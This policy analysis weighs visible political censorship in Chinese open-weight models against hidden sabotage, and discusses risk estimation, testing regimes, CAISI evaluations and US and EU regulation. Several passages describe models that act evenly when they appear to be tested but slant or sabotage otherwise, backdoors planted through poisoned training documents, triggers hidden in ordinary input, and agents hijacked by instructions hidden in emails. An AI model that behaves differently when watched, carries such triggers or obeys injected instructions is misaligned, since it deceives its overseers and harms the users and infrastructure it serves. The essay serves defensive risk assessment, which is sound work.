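A concealed slant could still influence readers without being noticed, which a visible tilt can't. For example, a model might discuss Taiwan evenly whenever the conversation looked like a test, but favour unification when it drafted local news before an election. Readers would have less reason to be suspicious, and researchers would find no slant to measure. That would count as hidden sabotage even though its purpose was persuasion. The visible tilt probably makes such a project less worthwhile, because it achieves some of the same effect with no extra work.

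### Dependence

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China made dependence central to their joint report. In their fourth finding, they call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

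Lawfare similarly argues that censorship and data leaks are real risks but "not the largest thing at stake", and that the contest over which countries' models become the base for everyone else's work is more important. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also presents the problem as a competition, in which America's strategy of betting on the most advanced models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

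This dependence comes from the models' price and performance, not from tilt or sabotage, and a known backdoor would drive customers away. China's leverage would come from its power to withhold the next model or change its licence terms. The House committees report that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The comparison with Huawei exaggerates how trapped these customers are. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. Kotasthane and colleagues think customers are not yet locked in, meaning that switching costs would not yet keep them if the free models stopped. If China restricted its best models before customers were locked in, developers would move to other open ones. China would have useful leverage only if its rivals needed a long time to catch up, perhaps 12 to 18 months.

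### Secrets

Political tilt can't be used to steal secrets. A downloaded model can't send data to its developer by itself, so a spy would need a concealed behaviour or some other means of access. For example, an office assistant might leak documents once its owner connects it to the web.

A service hosted in China is a much simpler way to collect information than an implant in published weights. Fedasiuk notes that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 through its API could contain up to 100,000 words, including a customer's code and earlier conversations. Chinese law requires the company to cooperate with state intelligence work. Remler adds that customers of such a service can't verify which model is answering or whether the company has altered the output. The operator could sabotage one answer to a customer and leave the next unaltered, whereas an implant in published weights would remain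 there for anyone to examine.

Customers who use a Chinese API already send it their data, so an implant is largely unnecessary for stealing their information. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, and for this kind of theft she is mostly right. But a defence contractor that runs Qwen on its own isolated machines sends nothing to China, and it is more likely than a small start-up to have secrets worth stealing. An implant, or insecure code that gives hackers a way in, could reach information there that a Chinese API would never receive.

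Open release may even reduce how much data Chinese companies receive. Cheung and Wang quote an interview in which Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said the company has to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". If so, customers' distrust of Chinese servers is leading Zhipu to offer a product that gives Chinese intelligence less data to read.

Accidental weaknesses could also take the place of planted ones. According to Remler, rules from 2021 require Chinese organisations to report software vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly. Remler also cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. An intelligence agency that learned about such a weakness early could exploit it, and this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary hacking. That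 possibility is a more convincing reason to think sabotage unnecessary than the models' politics.

### Disruption in a crisis

A sabotaged model might disable a power station, which open tilt can't do, if it controlled important equipment there and its trigger reached it. But nobody in Beijing can send a command to a copy on an isolated server, so the trigger would have to arrive in the model's normal input, perhaps as a date or a phrase in a news report. The customer's own fine-tuning might also weaken the behaviour, or the customer might have replaced the model before the crisis began. DoorDash says it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

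Breaking into a network avoids these problems. In February 2024 US agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had gained access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. The agencies believed the group wanted to be able to disrupt those systems in a crisis or war. China denies involvement. The group relied heavily on valid user accounts and tools already on its victims' computers, and didn't need a sabotaged AI model.

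Attackers can also use an open model as a tool instead of hiding something in it. The House committees describe breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This kind of attack doesn't require the victims to run Chinese AI.

If a state can already disrupt a power company in these ways, it has less reason to sabotage the company's language model. That reason may change as companies let AI agents run commands on important systems, where a concealed behaviour could do more damage than a bad login page. The model's position on Taiwan does not affect whether the state has reason to sabotage it.

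### What Beijing seems to want

The argument also depends on the assumption that Beijing intends the tilt to influence foreigners. Beijing certainly wants foreigners to use Chinese models. The House committees quote a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi urged the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan, which Cheung and Wang discuss, also calls for helping countries in the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities.

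These statements aren't about what the models tell people about China. In a directive about software, "international influence" may simply mean that many people abroad use the product. It could also mean persuading foreigners, but a government might use the same words about its universities or film industry.

Some Chinese writers do connect free models with political influence. Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that countries that receive Chinese open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany them. Cheung and Wang report that Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". Zhang is an academic rather than an official, and the rules he describes are about how to build and govern AI. A country could adopt Chinese technical standards without its people changing their views on political issues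 such as Tibet.

*Guided Intelligence*, the China Media Project report for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, argues that China has a broader aim of gaining a favourable position in global debates about AI governance while promoting a state-centred view of human rights. Tilted answers could help promote that view, but governments that want to censor their own chatbots could also learn from the Chinese method without believing any of the answers.

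Remler makes the stronger claim that the models' alignment with the party is deliberate and deepens with each generation. The scores cited in support are mixed. On CAISI's questions in Chinese, DeepSeek's score rose from 9.3% for R1 to 25.7% for R1-0528 four months later, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B later scored only about 14%. CAISI's scores from different evaluations also aren't directly comparable, so they can't establish a trend across the industry.

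Cook relies on evidence from outside China's usual list of forbidden subjects. Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service asked DeepSeek about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The answer mentioned international concern only vaguely and added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". In an audit by Policy Genome, a non-profit, DeepSeek's answers about the war were mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims or included misleading details.

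The slant clearly extends beyond Chinese domestic politics, as Cook argues, but it is weaker evidence of a campaign aimed at Europeans. A company that trained its model to protect China's image at home would probably also get favourable answers about Chinese diplomacy. The Russian answers could come from Russian state media in the training data, just as Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state media influenced American models. The audit also included only seven questions.

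### Companies with their own reasons

Much of the open release seems to need no political explanation. Besides prestige, Kotasthane and colleagues list low training costs, pressure on American companies' prices, cheap capital backed by the state, and demand for Chinese cloud services and other infrastructure. They find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They suggest that Beijing may have recognised the political value of a trend it didn't start and then encouraged it.

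Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in March 2024 that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to publish theirs. After Moonshot published Kimi K2 in 2025, he said that open weights could help it find customers, such as a start-up that wanted to build a legal assistant. The company seems to have changed its business plan, though a founder probably wouldn't tell an interviewer about a political instruction.

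Analysts disagree about the strategy behind the trend. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a feedback loop in which openness and low prices attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Kotasthane and colleagues cite the paper's conclusion that China is following a consistent strategy of its own, not just making do under American limits on chip sales. Cheung and Wang also see a deliberate strategy, but they think it compensates for China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world help improve the models faster than China could with its own hardware.

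Kotasthane and colleagues reject the related explanation that companies publish weights because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. They point out that Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud infrastructure, publishes the most models. But Webster notes that Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model behind its own API, probably for business reasons. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing its largest models and sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host them. Alibaba seems to be working out which approach earns more.

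If the tilt is a by-product of rules for the home market, Beijing may never have chosen it over sabotage as a way to influence foreigners. Beijing could plausibly come to value the effect without having planned it, and would then have a reason to leave the tilt in place. But that wouldn't show that an intelligence agency had considered backdoors and decided against them.

The Chinese government's public position fits the by-product explanation. According to Remler, China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 makes state sovereignty the organising principle of AI governance. Under that principle, each state regulates AI through its own laws, and China's political tests need no more justification than Europe's privacy rules. Remler considers the initiative the international counterpart of the party's control at home. The principle supports applying the tests to chatbots used in China, but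 it gives no reason why users in other countries should receive answers shaped by Chinese law.

### Do open methods replace covert ones?

China's wider behaviour is a problem for the substitution argument. Its large state media organisations openly publish its views, yet US agencies also accuse it of the Volt Typhoon intrusions. It also uses covert methods in propaganda, which suggests that open messaging has not made covert messaging unnecessary. Remler describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that used a DeepSeek-powered system to run targeted influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

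A defender can reply that none of these operations required a sabotaged model. A state might run fake accounts and break into networks but leave its companies' models alone, because the other methods are easier to control. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because other covert methods would then make sabotage unnecessary and political tilt would contribute little.

A separate objection is that the government that makes Alibaba censor Qwen could also order it to install a backdoor. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party. On this view, visible censorship shows that the government can make developers build what it wants into the weights.

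However, a company can follow a published content rule openly, whereas installing a backdoor would require it to trust its staff to keep a secret. The law also applies to Chinese companies whose models barely censor anything, so it doesn't make sabotage more likely in the models with the most tilt. But it does make a developer's commercial interest in honest products a weaker protection than it would be in a country where the company could take the government to court.

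A saboteur might not need the developer's help. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Anyone who could place such documents in a developer's training data, including a criminal or another government, might sabotage a model without the developer knowing. Fedasiuk also cites security researchers who found 352,000 suspicious files among the models on Hugging Face. That figure covers models from every country, and a suspicious file is not necessarily a model trained to misbehave.

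The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. That public finding doesn't establish that anyone has planted a backdoor, but their report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

### When tilt puts buyers off

The tilt may have more drawbacks for the state than the argument assumes. Lambert warns that many companies won't use Chinese models, even on their own servers, which suggests that some sales are already lost. Gorlla told Albergotti that financial firms hesitate partly because inherited censorship could distort their results, for instance when a model assesses risk in the Chinese property market. A bank might care much more about that distortion than about censored answers on Tiananmen.

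Censorship hasn't stopped Chinese models from spreading so far, as ChinaFile reported. Price and quality seem to matter more to most customers, especially those using the models for coding or customer service. But download totals may not show the loss of cautious customers such as banks and defence contractors, the ones a spy would most like to reach.

The substitution argument leaves out how buyers react to open tilt. Visible censorship reminds them that the Chinese state has some control over the model, and may lead them to inspect its code more carefully or keep it away from sensitive work. A saboteur would prefer a model that answers frankly about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and gives nobody a reason to look further. Tilt could therefore make sabotage harder without making it unnecessary. It could also make sabotage easier if a buyer downloads an "uncensored" version of Qwen and assumes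 that whoever removed the propaganda also removed any backdoor.

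## What should a risk assessment conclude from a censorship score?

A high censorship score means a buyer should expect refusals or slanted answers to questions like those in the test. It is very weak evidence of sabotage, because most Chinese models probably behave this way whether or not anyone has sabotaged them.

### What tilt adds to the probability of sabotage

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. It requires three numbers: the probability of sabotage before the test, the share of sabotaged models that would give the observed result, and the share of clean models that would give the same result. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these, so the numbers in this example are invented.

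Suppose that 1% of Chinese open-weight models contain hidden sabotage, and that 98% of the sabotaged models and 95% of the clean ones tilt. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would contain sabotage, and 98 of those would tilt. Of the 9,900 clean models, 9,405 would tilt. If a buyer's model tilts, the probability that it contains sabotage is:

98 / (98 + 9,405) ≈ 1.03%

The estimate has hardly moved from 1%. Finding that a model writes less secure code for some named clients than for others would be better evidence of sabotage. If 50% of sabotaged models and 10% of clean ones did this, the finding would raise the probability from 1% to about 4.8%.

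| Test result (invented figures) | Sabotaged models with this result | Clean models with this result | Probability of sabotage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political tilt | 98% | 95% | 1.03% |
| No political tilt | 2% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Client-dependent code gap | 50% | 10% | 4.8% |
| No client-dependent code gap | 50% | 90% | 0.6% |

Tilt multiplies the starting odds by 98/95, or about 1.03, and the code gap multiplies them by 5, whether the starting figure is 1% or something else.

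The result for a model without tilt is reassuring only if few saboteurs would choose a frank model, which is a guess. If 10% of sabotaged models were frank, because saboteurs wanted to avoid suspicion, finding no tilt would double the probability of sabotage to about 2%.

The code gap is also weaker evidence of sabotage if such gaps often arise by accident, as the code studies suggest they might. If 40% of clean models had one, finding a gap would raise the probability of sabotage to only about 1.2%.

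A model's political tilt can help a buyer estimate the risk of sabotage when they don't know where the model came from. If a product sold under a European name calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China, its developer may well have built it on Chinese weights. A buyer who thinks Chinese models are more likely than others to contain sabotage should then raise their estimate of that risk. Once the buyer knows the model is Chinese, its tilt adds almost no further evidence of sabotage.

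### Where the argument about motive belongs

The argument that open tilt makes sabotage unnecessary is about the Chinese state's incentives, so it affects the probability of sabotage that an analyst assigns before testing a model. An analyst persuaded by it might start at 0.5% instead of 1%. Finding tilt would then leave the estimate at about 0.52%, and finding a code gap would raise it to about 2.5%.

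If a particular model has a high censorship score, the analyst should not lower the estimate again, because that would count the same argument twice. The argument also applies to frank Chinese models, since the state could rely on the slanted ones for influence and would have no more need to sabotage the frank ones.

Chinese rules require political compliance from every AI service offered to the public, so a high censorship score is little evidence of whether Beijing chose political alignment over sabotage for a particular model. The score would matter more if Beijing chose one or the other for each model, because a high score would then suggest that it had chosen alignment for that one.

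### Likelier is not the same as more important

In another example with invented numbers, a company uses a Chinese model to answer customers' questions and to write software for an electricity supplier. There is a 95% chance that the chatbot will give slanted answers this year, and the resulting complaints and corrections would cost $50,000. There is also a 1% chance that the model contains sabotage and, if it does, a 5% chance that the sabotage will harm the company this year, at a cost of $100 million.

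- **Expected cost of tilt:** 0.95 × $50,000 = $47,500
- **Expected cost of sabotage:** 0.01 × 0.05 × $100,000,000 = $50,000

The two expected costs are nearly equal, although harm from tilt is 1,900 times as likely. Tilt can therefore be the more likely form of influence without being the bigger problem for this company.

Equal expected costs don't justify equal spending on tests. If a $10,000 tilt test let the company prevent 80% of the harm from tilt, it would save $38,000. If a $10,000 search for sabotage had a one in ten chance of finding it in time, it would save only $5,000. The company might do better spending that money on reviewing the code and restricting what the model can access. If those precautions halved the expected loss from sabotage, they would save $25,000 and also catch some accidental flaws.

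The sabotage figure is much less certain than the tilt figure. If the true chance of sabotage were 0.1%, its expected cost would be $5,000. But expected cost understates how much the company should fear a loss that could bankrupt it. Counting only the company's losses also leaves out harm to other people, such as households that lose power or customers who are misinformed about Taiwan's history.

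### Matching the test to the use

A buyer should start with the job the model will do. A general censorship score is based on questions other people chose, usually run in different software from the buyer's, so it may be a poor guide to that job. DeepSeek-R1, for example, censored its answers to direct questions but not its translations of banned articles.

| Use | What to test | What the test can miss |
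|---|---|---|
| News | Summaries and rankings of real stories, including stories about China and Taiwan | Omitted stories that the testers don't know about, and events after the test |
| Education | Students' questions, with follow-ups and spelling mistakes | Missing facts in otherwise accurate answers |
| Translation | Passages with disputed names and political terms, in both directions | Small changes of meaning that only a specialist would notice |
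| Policy drafting | The same brief about China and about a comparable country | Framing that the reviewers share, or a slant that affects both countries |
| Coding | The same program for different named clients and subjects, attacked with real exploits | Triggers that nobody tries |
| Agents | The same task for different clients and subjects, with a record of every action | Behaviour that appears only after long use or outside the test system |

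The first four uses require tests in every language the product will support. *Guided Intelligence*, the China Media Project report for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, reports that NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek, answered a question about an area claimed by China, Malaysia and Indonesia differently depending on the language used. A Singaporean government-backed model built on Qwen3 repeated propaganda in some languages but not others. Testing either product only in English would have revealed little about how it behaved in other languages.

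The test should also use the finished product, including its instructions, search tool and compressed copy of the weights. When the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking in English about organising cross-border protests, without naming a country, it answered as if Chinese law applied. Its answers could also change with the search tool a company connects.

Someone who knows the subject should read at least a sample of the answers. The researchers distinguish "hard propaganda", which is short, blunt and full of slogans, from "soft propaganda", which looks like an ordinary answer. When they asked DeepSeek how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no figure, on the grounds that it should avoid speculation, and instead described the government's swift response. A program that counts apologies would miss this, and a reader who had never heard of the collapsed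 schools might find the answer reasonable.

A buyer such as a power company can test whether mentioning its own name, sites or suppliers in coding tasks triggers sabotage, which a public laboratory would be unlikely to try. The trigger could still be something else, such as a date or a combination of words.

These tests also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one Hirundo reported between two defence contractors, a tester would need about 300 apps for each client, compared with Hirundo's 190. Testing more names also produces more false alarms. A company that compares 20 client names with a neutral one at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one false alarm even if the names make no difference.

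The company can reject flawed code without knowing why the model wrote the flaw. It should inspect the code for every client, including the neutral ones, because Hirundo's neutral apps were often insecure too.

Agents also need to be tested for hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In CAISI's 2025 simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports better results for that newer model, which none of the publicly available attacks hijacked. GLM-5.2 also resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones.

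That test measures a weakness that outsiders can exploit, not a planted behaviour. CAISI varied the attack, the attacker's goal and where the attack was hidden, but does not describe varying the organisation the agent worked for. Repeating the test with different organisations' names would show whether the agent protects some less well than others.

### What CAISI publishes now

President Trump's AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to assess "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems as well as their security weaknesses. In 2025, CAISI published results on Chinese Communist Party narratives for DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking. Its 2026 reports on three newer Chinese models contain no such results.

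The CAISI report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only the model's abilities and cost. The GLM-5.2 report also covers hijacking and safeguards against misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only the model's cyber abilities and the safeguards around them.

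None of the three reports explains why political tests are missing. CAISI may have run them without publishing the results, or it may have prioritized cyberattacks as the models became better at them. Its published narrative scores cover models from 2025, so a buyer who wants a score for a newer model has to rely on other testers, some of whom sell alternatives or repairs.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* attributes to CAISI the claim that each new Chinese model is more closely aligned with the Communist Party. The three reports can't support that claim either.

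Adding a political test would probably take little extra setup or compute. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, which is also the right setup for measuring political tilt in the weights. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI allowed the model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to break into a simulated network. A thousand political answers of a thousand tokens each would use one million.

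Short deadlines are another problem. A June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of the release of an advanced Chinese model. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week, and CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 results a month after the model came out. Three days would be enough to ask a model several hundred questions about China, but not to search seriously for hidden triggers. A fast report could easily leave readers with more confidence than its tests justify.

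Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations, but more money would not have prevented the delay it describes with DeepSeek-R1. CAISI tested the model within a week of its release, and the results then stayed in the Commerce Department for months.

Developers' own tests leave gaps as well. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes for such models, and most met none. The American government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

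### What the House committees want

The two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere made 12 recommendations in November 2026. Smalley reports that the recommendations include a standard for where companies obtain their models, an "AI bill of materials", systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure. The committees' announcement, reposted by Targeted News Service, also calls for removing Chinese open-weight models from federal systems.

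A bill of materials would list the models and other components inside a product. If Anysphere had published one, customers would have known from the start that Composer 2 contained a Moonshot model. The House Homeland Security Committee's proposals on this subject, listed under "Know What Is Running", are useful whichever risk worries a buyer more, because a newsroom and a power company both need to know which model they are testing.

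The evaluation proposal is harder to judge because its value depends on what evaluators measure. Running more of the ordinary evaluations would not be enough. The committees themselves distrust those evaluations, which helps explain why they want a ban as well as tests for the most sensitive uses.

The committees also want the United States to build an open-weight alternative. In announcing the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China described companies as choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A good American alternative would reduce companies' exposure to both political tilt and sabotage, and no one would need to estimate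 either risk first.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their computer systems. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek", and that China objected.

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the order in the committee's statement *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The statement accuses DeepSeek of helping the Chinese Communist Party spy, steal and get around chip controls, but doesn't mention slanted answers. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act, which has not passed, would extend the ban to all models from countries the United States treats as foreign adversaries.

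The phrase "developed using DeepSeek" plainly covers a chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights. It might also cover CTGT's American model, which was trained on DeepSeek's answers to finance problems and showed no sign of inheriting its censorship. But an order that covers only DeepSeek would not apply to a Qwen model with a stronger tilt on Taiwan.

### The alleged gap in European law

The *Guided Intelligence* report for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency argues that the EU's AI Act could let a DeepSeek-based model into a high-risk service, such as a government one, without anyone identifying it as DeepSeek.

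The paper describes a case in which a developer outside the EU adapts DeepSeek, renames it and puts it on Hugging Face, as DeepSeek's licence allows. A European company then downloads the renamed model and offers it to the public. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "providers", who develop AI systems, and lighter ones on "deployers", who only use them. The European company would count as a deployer, so it would have to tell users that they were dealing with AI but would not have to say which model it was.

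According to the paper, a company that substantially retrains a model or puts its own name on it becomes a provider. The gap therefore applies only to a European company that leaves the downloaded model largely unchanged and keeps the original developer's name.

The paper recommends that the Act require deployers to disclose prominently which foundation model they use, and predicts that this will cost companies nothing extra. That is optimistic, because a company that downloads a renamed model may not know which foundation model it was built on. Disclosure would work better if the duty applied at every step, including to the developer who renamed the model.

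A label would help buyers more than readers. A school that learns its tutoring program runs on Qwen can ask for test results in its own language. The students may not know what to do with the same information, and the experiment with American and Chinese labels gives little reason to think a label would protect them. Just Security also argues that labels mean little unless the public can see thorough evaluations. The label "Built on Qwen" would apply to both Abeja's model, which kept some official positions, and Nous Research's, which lost most of them.

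### For and against rules based on origin

The best argument for judging models by origin is that no test can rule out a hidden trigger. A government that waited for proof of sabotage might get it only after the damage was done. Just Security describes two American precedents that did not require such proof. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services and its software had deep access to customers' computers. The ban did not depend on how well the software worked. In January 2025 the department issued a broader rule restricting connected-car technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

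The Kaspersky comparison fits a Chinese API better than a downloaded model. An antivirus maker regularly updates its software and could use an update to attack a customer, but Alibaba can't change a copy of Qwen on someone else's server. The comparison fits a downloaded model better when a company gives the model control of important systems, because a trigger already in the weights could then do damage without an update.

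Origin rules are also simple to apply when everyone knows where a model comes from, but harder to apply to models that have been adapted and renamed. A ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a careless user could break it without realising. It would also miss problems in models from elsewhere, including insecure code from American models and the party's wording that those models pick up from Chinese websites.

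Bans have drawbacks even when the government enforces them well. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance says open-weight models lower AI costs across many industries. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights increase competition and let customers control their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Both defend open-weight models in general, so their arguments count against a ban on Chinese models only to the extent that the alternatives are worse or more expensive.

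Just Security argues for applying the same standards to every model and using published tests to justify any restrictions on Chinese ones, because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to companies and allies. The proposed standards would cover hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with an adversary, and a model that passed would count as safe. That conclusion is too strong, because passing would be much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoors than that it doesn't repeat party slogans.

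A combined standard could also repeat the mistake of treating political tilt as evidence of sabotage. A model might lose a contract to write factory software because of its answers about Tiananmen, while one that answers frankly but has a hidden flaw passes. Reporting a separate result for each risk would avoid this and let a newsroom and a factory set different limits.

Origin rules make the most sense for the few uses where sabotage would be disastrous and good alternatives exist, such as power grid control systems. Banning Chinese models from a shop's customer chatbot would remove very little sabotage risk, and the shop can test for political tilt directly. The House committees' proposed limits on federal work and sensitive infrastructure fit this approach better than a general ban would, although "federal contract work" could include low-risk uses, such as a contractor sorting invoices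 with Qwen.
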